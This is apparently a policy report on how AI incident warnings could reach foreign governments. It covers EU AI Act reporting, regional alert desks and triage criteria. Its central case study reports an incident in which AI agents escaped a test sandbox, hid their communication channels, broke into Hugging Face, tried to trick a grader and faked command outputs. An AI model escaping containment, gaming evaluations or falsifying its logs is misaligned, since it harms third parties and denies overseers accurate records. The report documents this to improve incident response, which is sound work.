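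The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU therefore already has a version of the no-fault rule that a notification treaty would need.

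The recommendation to the authorities would be the most useful part for an alert service, because a duty officer could pass it on almost unchanged. But neither the code's list nor the OECD's form has an item for urgency.

While the incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds an analysis of the causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. Analysts could use the near-miss data for early warning, but it may arrive months after the event.

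The Office's AI safety unit presumably reads the reports, though the Commission has not described how it sorts them. The unit can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which recently met for the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, so it suits early warning better than emergencies.

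The Office can also hear about incidents from insiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an inbox where employees and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Either channel could reveal an incident that the developer had missed or hidden.

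### Who outside the EU may see it

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. Its rules for sharing that information depend on who would receive it.

| Recipient | May the Office share the confidential report? |
|---|---|
| National AI authorities in the EU | Yes, and they must keep it confidential |
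| A regulator outside the EU | Yes, where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement with it gives adequate protection |
| A foreign AI institute without regulatory powers | Doubtful, since the article mentions only "regulatory authorities" |
| An international organisation | The article provides no route |

This is awkward for an alert service because most members of the institute network lack regulatory powers. The Office might be free to send a report to a foreign consumer regulator but not to the institute best able to understand it. The EU belongs to the network, but its membership isn't a confidentiality arrangement.

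A warning without the confidential details would be much easier to send. If agents were exploiting a flaw in widely used hospital software, the Office could name the software and the flaw without revealing anything about the model. Article 78 also preserves any existing rights and duties to spread warnings, but it doesn't create a duty to warn other countries. Officials who feared a lawsuit from the company might prefer to wait for legal advice.

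The EU would need either an amendment or an international agreement for a host to receive full reports. The EU can join treaties in its own right, and those treaties bind its institutions. A notification treaty could therefore require the Office to forward urgent reports and the host to protect them.

### What companies have told the Office

The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it about the attack on Hugging Face, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their hacking incidents before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So the Office knew about the attack on Hugging Face by the time OpenAI identified its models on 21 July. It could have warned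 other governments then, but it had no procedure for doing so.

The record since then is worse. In May, OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers revealed this in September, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there.

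News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the European Commission that its agents had used a German wiki as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Asked about the wiki, a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent "an incident report" but wouldn't say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

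Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers accidents during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Anselm Küsters, of the German think tank cep, concludes that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies did have to report it but may not have to report future incidents.

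The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act may apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The code also asks signatories to report incidents throughout a model's life. Still, the law should state this plainly, because the most capable models are often unreleased, and a company's lawyers shouldn't have to settle the question before anyone reports an incident.

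### New powers and office hours

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office can also interview a company's staff and cut off the company's access to the EU market. These powers would be most useful during triage, when a company might otherwise refuse to hand over an agent's records. But the Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model itself, which would be difficult in the middle of the night.

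The European Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which must be too late.) According to Mondaq, these companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data, and the Commission sent separate questions about safety and monitoring to developers it has not named. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

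In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the hacking incidents, reportedly because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an investigation, though Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has not found a breach. The request came about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is reasonable for a regulator but too slow to help in an emergency.

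The Office is larger than most AI safety institutes. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people in July, and McNeil reported that the Commission was adding 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office as badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The dozen people needed for a round-the-clock alert desk would be 30% of a 40-person unit.

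The Commission has not announced a duty rota or emergency number for the AI Office. The Office's web forms accept messages at any hour, as the inbox at Services Australia did, but that does not mean someone is there to read them. If the staff work a 40-hour week, nobody is on duty 76% of the time, and a report that arrives at 6 pm on Friday may wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday.

The cheapest remedy is probably to use the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, which already works day and night on floods, earthquakes and other disasters. It could also take calls about AI, with someone from the safety unit on standby, much as Estonia does for police requests.

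### How a health alert reaches Brussels and the WHO

The EU has run alert systems in other fields for decades, and they connect with the wider world in different ways.

| EU system | What it carries | Connection beyond the EU |
|---|---|---|
| ECURIE, which followed the Chernobyl disaster | Radiological emergencies | Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, is itself a party to the nuclear Early Notification Convention |
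| Early Warning and Response System | Serious cross-border threats to health | Governments notify the WHO in parallel |
| Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX | Dangerous consumer products | The EU supplies recall data to the OECD's portal and sends China notices about Chinese products |

The system for reporting health emergencies is the best model for AI emergencies. Suppose hospitals in Lisbon report a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Portugal's health authority assesses the cluster under the WHO's International Health Regulations. If it may be an international emergency, Portugal must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. Under EU Regulation 2022/2371, it must also enter an alert in the EU's alert system before or at the same time as it notifies the WHO.

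Health authorities across the EU can then see the alert. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control assesses the risk, and national officials discuss travel advice or testing in a joint committee. Meanwhile, the WHO does its own checks and decides what to tell other countries. EU officials can't delay or soften the message to the WHO, because Portugal sends it directly.

An AI service could copy this rule by having companies or governments notify the AI Office and the global host at the same time. Otherwise the Office would have to forward each report, and the delivery of urgent reports would depend on its working hours. But the health rules bind governments, while Article 55 reports come from companies, so the EU would have to change the law to require companies to notify the global host too.

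The notices to China are also encouraging because they show that the EU can share safety warnings with a country outside its alliances when the subject is narrow and practical. However, information about a faulty appliance is much less sensitive than information about an unreleased AI model.

### Southeast Asia, Africa and the Americas

Other regions have useful institutions, but none seems to have an office that companies must notify about AI incidents.

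The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in 2025 to set up an AI safety network. ASEAN also has a regional cyber response team to help national teams share information, and a disaster centre in Jakarta that monitors hazards around the clock. The disaster centre could answer a call about an AI emergency at night and pass it to the cyber team.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it doesn't create an alert desk. The union's closest model for one is its public health agency, Africa CDC, which tracks outbreaks and coordinates responses among the 55 member states. In the Americas, the Organization of American States connects government cyber response teams through a network called CSIRTAmericas, which already circulates technical warnings. Adding AI incidents to those warnings would be easier than building a new network.

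### What small states would gain and lose

The main benefit of a shared regional contact point would be having someone available to answer at any hour. Staffing one round-the-clock post takes six salaries, or roughly half a salary for each of ASEAN's 11 members. The contact point could also translate alerts, explain them to governments without specialists, and keep trying to reach any member that didn't answer.

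A region may also have more influence over companies. Malta would struggle to get a frontier developer's records on its own, but the AI Office can demand them on behalf of a market of about 450 million people. The African Union and ASEAN can't fine developers, so their members would gain less influence unless they agreed on common reporting laws.

If regional desks could decide which alerts to pass on, small states would lose much of this benefit. If a desk took an hour to review each alert, delivery could take two hours, twice the limit. A power cut or an unstaffed night shift at one desk could leave a whole region uninformed. Officials might also hesitate to pass on a warning that would embarrass a powerful member state or a local company, such as the French developer Mistral in the EU.

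If alerts went only through regional bodies, states outside any strong regional body would have nobody to forward alerts to them. The host should therefore send each alert to national contact points and regional desks at the same time. A regional desk could add advice or a translation, but it shouldn't be able to hold the alert back.

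## How would a warning get from a company to foreign governments?

A host can pass on only the warnings it receives. In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, the company responsible was slow to warn others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, but it didn't connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July.

### From the first signs to the public statement

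Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, but the entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages.

| Date | Event | Why the warning went no further |
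|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team notices at about the same time | OpenAI apparently had no clear rule for escalating such behaviour, since it is only now adding one |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken control of Artifactory, and shut it down | Senior staff don't realise that agents are using it to exchange messages. Tests resume on 7 July |
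| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice and says it has told law enforcement | It doesn't know whose model attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company has made the connection |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | Nothing yet points to Hugging Face |
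| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and calls the company, which recognises them | OpenAI goes public the next day |

The longest delay was inside OpenAI, where 54 days passed between the first escape and the alert that stopped the tests. No international host could have shortened it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is hard to check. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI's own account is the only source for what staff knew in May and June.

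A host might have helped more between 16 and 20 July, when each company had part of the answer. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the internet name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which would have pointed straight to OpenAI. It isn't public when Hugging Face found it. If it had the name by 17 July, a duty officer comparing notes from both companies could have solved the case three days earlier. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that first contact to 16 July.)

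Safety filters also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran a downloadable Chinese model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. An alert desk should have a similar model ready.

### What governments heard

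The victim contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said it had also informed law enforcement and other authorities, but Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* gives no dates. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* quotes a White House official as saying science adviser Michael Kratsios had been briefed. The European Commission learned of the incident before the public did, as the previous section described.

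There is no public record of a warning to any other foreign government. A ministry that learned about the attack from the news would have struggled to check its own systems, because neither company had published the exact date of the attack by 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

The agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. This is sensible, but it means a government learns about a breach in its country only if the owner passes the message on.

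### American and Chinese reporting rules

Outside the EU, the most relevant duties to report are in state law in the United States and in national cybersecurity rules in China.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | May the recipient tell other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | It may forward reports to the federal government and state bodies. Foreign governments are not on the list |
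| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The act sets up no route for this |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Harm to networks or data above a set level, such as a leak affecting a million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | For most operators, the provincial branch of the CAC, China's AI regulator | The measures set up no route for this |

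SB 53 probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the damage was presumably far below that amount. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models did try to trick the software that graded them, so a regulator could argue that this provision applied.

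Even if the law did apply, it would have achieved little. Counting from 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement. New York's would have been 23 July if its act had been in force. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, but adding another American recipient would not help the warning reach a foreign government.

The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and it is voluntary. An auditor might discover that a company had kept quiet about an incident, but probably only long afterwards.

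China's deadlines are much closer to what an alert service needs. A provincial office has one hour to report a major incident to the national CAC, so the central government could know within five hours. But the measures seem to be written to cover damage to networks in China. If a Chinese company's AI agent hacked a hospital in Brazil without harming anything in China, the company might have no duty to report it.

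Another Chinese rule, from 2021, could limit what a company tells the host directly. It forbids giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. OpenAI's agents escaped through this kind of flaw. A Chinese developer in the same position could tell the host that an agent had escaped, but might not be allowed to explain how.

### What a cloud provider can see and do

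Cloud providers rent out the computers on which most AI systems run. They know which account is using which machines, how much computing power it uses and where its network traffic goes. They also keep records of commands to create a server or read a stored password. They usually can't read encrypted traffic, and they don't know what a developer has asked its AI agent to do.

A provider can suspend an account, disconnect a machine or cancel its access keys. It can also preserve logs and copy a disk before anyone wipes it. These records are useful because OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs. OpenAI found no sign that this had affected the logs its monitors rely on, but investigators could compare those logs with another company's copy.

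A provider may notice an escape before the developer does, because the agent starts using other people's machines. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. The break-in happened about 44 hours before the agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Someone watching the application might have seen commands that its owner had not sent.

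In practice, they would have been hard to recognise as an attack. Modal's own platform was not breached, and customers use such services to run all kinds of unusual code. The agents also hid their traffic. Once they controlled some of Hugging Face's servers, a script on each one fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so the connections led to an ordinary website. In OpenAI's account, the alarms came from the two companies' own monitoring, not from a cloud provider.

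Cutting off a customer can also do harm. Suspending Hugging Face's cloud account would have stopped the agents but taken down a service that thousands of innocent companies rely on. The provider should normally save the logs and call the customer first, then call the developer if it can identify one.

The law also limits what providers can share and with whom. The US Stored Communications Act lets them voluntarily give a customer's files to an American authority in an emergency that endangers life, but has no such exception for foreign governments. A provider's warning to the host would therefore have to omit the contents of customers' files. It could still list the internet addresses involved and the times of the connections, which most recipients would need to search their own records.

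### Three routes to the host

A company could warn the host through its own government, contact the host directly or go through an industry body.

| Route | Speed | Liability | Trade secrets | Home state's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the home government | Slow, since at least one more office has to act | The government that receives the report may also prosecute | Domestic law protects them | It can delay or edit the message |
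| Direct to the host | Fastest, with a single call | The message could become evidence in court | The host must be able to protect them | Little, unless it forbids the call |
| Through an industry body | Quick among members, slower if they must approve what leaves the group | Each member's lawyers may want changes | Competitors may learn them | Indirect, through pressure on members |

Sending warnings through the home government fits existing law best, since companies in California and China already report to officials. However, a Californian report would have to pass from the state to the federal government, then to whichever office deals with the host. Each office could stop it, with or without good reason. The federal government has already shown that it wants control over what American AI companies send abroad. After blocking foreign access to Anthropic's models, it told OpenAI to pause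 the release of more powerful ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It may also want to approve any warning that describes how an unreleased model broke into a foreign company.

That wish can be reasonable. The message might reveal a software flaw that American agencies are still trying to fix, or name a victim that is still vulnerable to attack. But reviewing it could take days, and officials would be most tempted to withhold it when the incident embarrassed them.

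Calling the host directly avoids this delay, but company lawyers will worry about making the call. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August, and other states told the company to preserve documents. Hugging Face had also complained to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* couldn't establish whether it would withdraw the complaint after OpenAI came forward. A lawyer who expects a subpoena will want to check every word of a first message. The no-fault article in the treaty sketch would help, but only in the courts of countries that had joined.

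Early accounts can also harm bystanders. On 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. If the host had forwarded an earlier account, governments might have questioned the wrong people in the meantime. A company's first message should therefore name the affected software and addresses, and leave out anyone whose role is uncertain.

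The obvious industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. The agreement covers flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

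This could be a good channel for technical warnings. When OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory in early July, it told the program's developer, JFrog. It could also have told the forum's other members, who might have been testing agents behind similar software. But the agreement wasn't designed to alert governments, and the six companies didn't include Hugging Face or any Chinese developer. A company would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main competitors before the rest of the world heard about it.

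The best arrangement is probably for the company to send a short warning to its home government and the host at the same time. The government could add information or ask the host to restrict a detail, but it couldn't stop the warning. The full logs could stay with the home government and a few specialists. The United States and China would each have to state in writing that companies may legally send these warnings, and China would need to make an exception to its rule on software flaws. If either refused, the next best option would be to require that government to forward the company's warning to the host within an hour.

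OpenAI has already built the internal half of such a system. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. That would be a convenient point at which to call the host if an agent may have reached someone else's systems. The host would receive some false alarms, but it would hear within about an hour of detection.

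### Plans that other organisations can't see

Companies are unlikely to improvise these calls well. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and include too little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. The argument is conceptual and draws on leading developers' policies and comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. The paper has no dataset and doesn't score the policies systematically, so it explains the problem better than it shows how widespread the problem is.

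Mengesha finds that the policies have clear internal triggers. For example, a company may promise to add safeguards before releasing a model that crosses a danger threshold. But the policies lack plans for events that cut across their categories, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself. The other fields have settled more in advance. Health rules set deadlines for reporting an outbreak, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for describing accidents.

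The paper attributes the gap mainly to economics. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A published plan also limits what managers can do later, so they prefer to keep it vague. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate experiments Mengesha cites, players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes.

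The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write a set of emergency scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

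For example, an American company's AI agent might enter a foreign hospital's network through a rented server. The developer might file a plan to stop the agent and call the FBI, the cloud provider a plan to save its logs, and the FBI a plan to open an investigation. Each plan could look sensible, but a reviewer who read all three would see that none included calling the hospital's government.

Mengesha thinks a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now and proposes starting with national, bilateral or industry schemes that could be linked later. That would suit an alert service, because a national registry could require every plan to name a foreign contact point. Mengesha also admits that organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out.

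The events at OpenAI also suggest that a plan in a registry helps only if on-call staff know what it says, since they decided on 27 June to let the test continue. Drills should therefore begin with an ambiguous alert to the engineer on duty, and the organisers should time how long the alert takes to reach a foreign government.

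## Could an international secretariat tell an emergency from a false alarm?

Once a warning reaches the host, a duty officer has perhaps an hour to decide whether to pass it on. A secretariat could make that decision reasonably well if it knew whom to call for missing records and a provisional answer were enough. It couldn't establish in an hour why an AI system had acted as it did. After the Hugging Face attack, that took three analysts several weeks, with OpenAI's help.

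### Four questions for the first hours

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Server logs, and a call back to the sender on a number already on file | The victim and the sender |
| Is AI a cause? | The agent's transcript, which records its instructions, reasoning and commands; access to the model, to test whether it could have done this | The developer or, for a downloadable model, whoever is running it |
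| Is it spreading? | Internet addresses, traffic records and reports from other victims | Cloud providers, network operators and national cyber agencies |
| Who can stop it? | Records of who owns the accounts and machines | The developer, the cloud provider and their governments |

Suppose a bank in Nairobi reports that an AI agent is moving through its payment system. The secretariat's duty officer calls the bank, asks for a few log entries and finds out which cloud provider owns the IP addresses in them. Cyber agencies in other countries can search for the same addresses. These checks might take only an hour, but proving that AI is involved would take longer, because a human attacker with good software can leave similar traces. The officer shouldn't wait for that proof, since other banks would need to block the same addresses either way.

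Public traces reveal even less about an agent's purpose. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the Hugging Face attack with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard. Investigators could count the wiki's edits and the names that agents had given themselves, but only OpenAI had the records to determine whether the agents' tasks were part of training or testing.

Governments can work out in advance who could stop an AI system in an emergency, and they probably need to. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model or mobilising institutions, against a set of crisis scenarios. In most cases, governments couldn't use the capability in time without preparation. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no substitute. These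 results are tentative, because at most two people rated each capability and another 52 capabilities remain unrated.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew on rules from health, finance, cyber security and nuclear safety to write eight criteria for AI incidents. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
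2. Do existing rules exclude the case, for example because it is military?
3. Is it on a short list of events that always require escalation? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
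6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The authors then tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Their "alert" is a milder outcome than an emergency alert from a host.

| Outcome | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Countries need to coordinate | Cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group using Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation |
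| Alert (2) | Countries should share information or offer help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | No international response | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents where AI's role was easy to identify, such as the espionage campaign. The ricin case is less reassuring because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That will often be true in the first hour of an emergency, so an alert desk should treat "don't know" under the first criterion as a reason to continue to the next one.

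The criteria also lack a separate test of urgency. Gomez and colleagues considered how fast an incident spreads only as part of criterion 6. As a result, long-running psychological harm gets the same outcome as an active hacking campaign, although waking a duty officer at 3 am would help only with the hacking campaign. The host would need to add an urgency rating, as it would for the OECD's definitions.

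The deepfake case shows how much depends on the assessor. At the peak, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including minors. AI was clearly a cause, no exclusion applied, and the case was not on the list for immediate escalation. A single image might have scored 2 or 3 for severity and gone no further. But the images had a common cause, so criterion 4 allowed the assessors to judge them together. Millions of images reached level 4 or 5 under criterion 5. They also spread across borders, which the rules require before severe harm leads to escalation.

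That severity score is debatable. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the case didn't reach level 4 in any category of harm, because the descriptions fit poorly with harms such as loss of dignity. It scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for adding up the scores. A stricter assessor could have decided not to escalate the case on severity grounds.

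### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues found four design patterns in current rules that lead officials to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may notice the theft but never see the damage.
- **Judging each incident alone.** A thousand small incidents with one cause can then all stay below the threshold. EU rules for banks and other financial firms already require them to combine related computer failures.
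- **Using legal tests that nobody can apply in practice.** The EU's AI Act counts a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident, but a developer can't look for that in its data without measurable signs.
- **Treating a continuing harm as a single event.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A harm like this has no clear start or end, so a rule would either trigger permanently or never.

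For continuing harms, the paper suggests measuring the normal rate and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. That is a good task for early-warning analysts, though they would need comparable data from several developers.

The study is small, and the researchers wrote the criteria they tested. They also chose well-documented cases, whereas a duty officer will mostly receive incomplete reports. Most importantly for an alert service, they didn't test the criteria on a large batch of ordinary or mistaken reports, so the study can't show how often the criteria would cause a false alarm.

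### Eleven false alarms for each real emergency

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones even if triage is good. Suppose the host receives 1,000 reports a year, five of which concern real emergencies, and its staff flag 90% of the real ones and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. They would flag about 50 false alarms a year and four or five real emergencies.

| | Real emergencies | Other reports | Total |
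|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |

Only about 8% of the flagged reports are real, up from 0.5% of the original reports. The host would raise an alarm roughly once a week, but only one every two or three months would be real. That is accurate enough to justify asking governments to search their logs, but not asking them to disconnect hospitals.

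A second check with the same accuracy would cut the alarms to between six and seven a year, and 62% of them would be real, but the host would miss almost one emergency a year instead of one every two years. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If both checks rely on the same developer's account, the second will help less.

A round-the-clock desk needs five or six people however few reports it receives. At 1,000 reports a year, it would receive fewer than three a day. If each took two hours to read, again for illustration, reading them all would fill less than a quarter of the year's 8,760 hours, so the host would mostly be paying to have someone on duty between reports.

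### What outside analysts needed at OpenAI

A full investigation requires far more information than a duty officer could collect in an hour, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They had planned one visit but needed three because the first sets of records were incomplete.

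| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 agent transcripts and, late on the last day, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with more explanation from OpenAI's staff | A fuller report, although the transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | An account based on more than 90% of the activity on the message board |

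The analysts also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber filters, because the filters had interfered with the work. AI agents did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that METR thinks a careful human would have avoided, but people alone couldn't have covered so much material in the time.

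METR published its findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. These fakes were small, obvious experiments, but they show that a company can honestly hand over a false log.

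The analysts couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or collect records directly from the company's systems. They couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Their remit didn't cover the full extent of the break-in, which other governments would have wanted to know first. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. METR says that, apart from the cuts the report describes, OpenAI withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions.

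An alert desk would have had to act much sooner, because on 11 July the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. The desk could have warned others without understanding the agents' motives. A few internet addresses and stolen passwords would have been more useful, and OpenAI eventually identified its victim from credentials in the agents' files.

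The host would have to reserve full investigations for a few cases. If each of the 54 flagged reports in the illustration required as much work as METR's visits, the analysts would need about 970 working days a year. Computing alone would cost about $22 million, roughly seven times the estimated cost of the whole alert desk.

### How the WHO and the IAEA sort reports

WHO screens far more material than an AI alert desk is likely to receive. Its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) counts about 666,000 raw signals for the week of 15 to 21 June. Only 36 met the threshold for closer assessment, and 33 of those were distinct. WHO escalated 23 and verified four new events that week.

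Signals arrive at about 66 a minute, so software presumably does the first sorting. The 36 remaining cases come to about five a day, which a small team could handle, though the bulletin doesn't give the number of staff. The raw total is a poor measure of workload because WHO has evidently counted signals in different ways. It reported 1.2 million for all of 2024, which is less than two weeks' worth at the June rate. It verified 494 threats that year, or between nine and ten a week.

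WHO also checks events in stages. According to WHO's *Alert and response*, staff make an initial risk assessment of every verified event and a more detailed one if the event may need operational support. An AI host could similarly keep its specialists for the reports that pass a first check.

However, an AI secretariat couldn't rely on public sources as heavily as one that monitors disease outbreaks. An outbreak sends people to clinics, but the only traces of the Medicare breach were in private logs.

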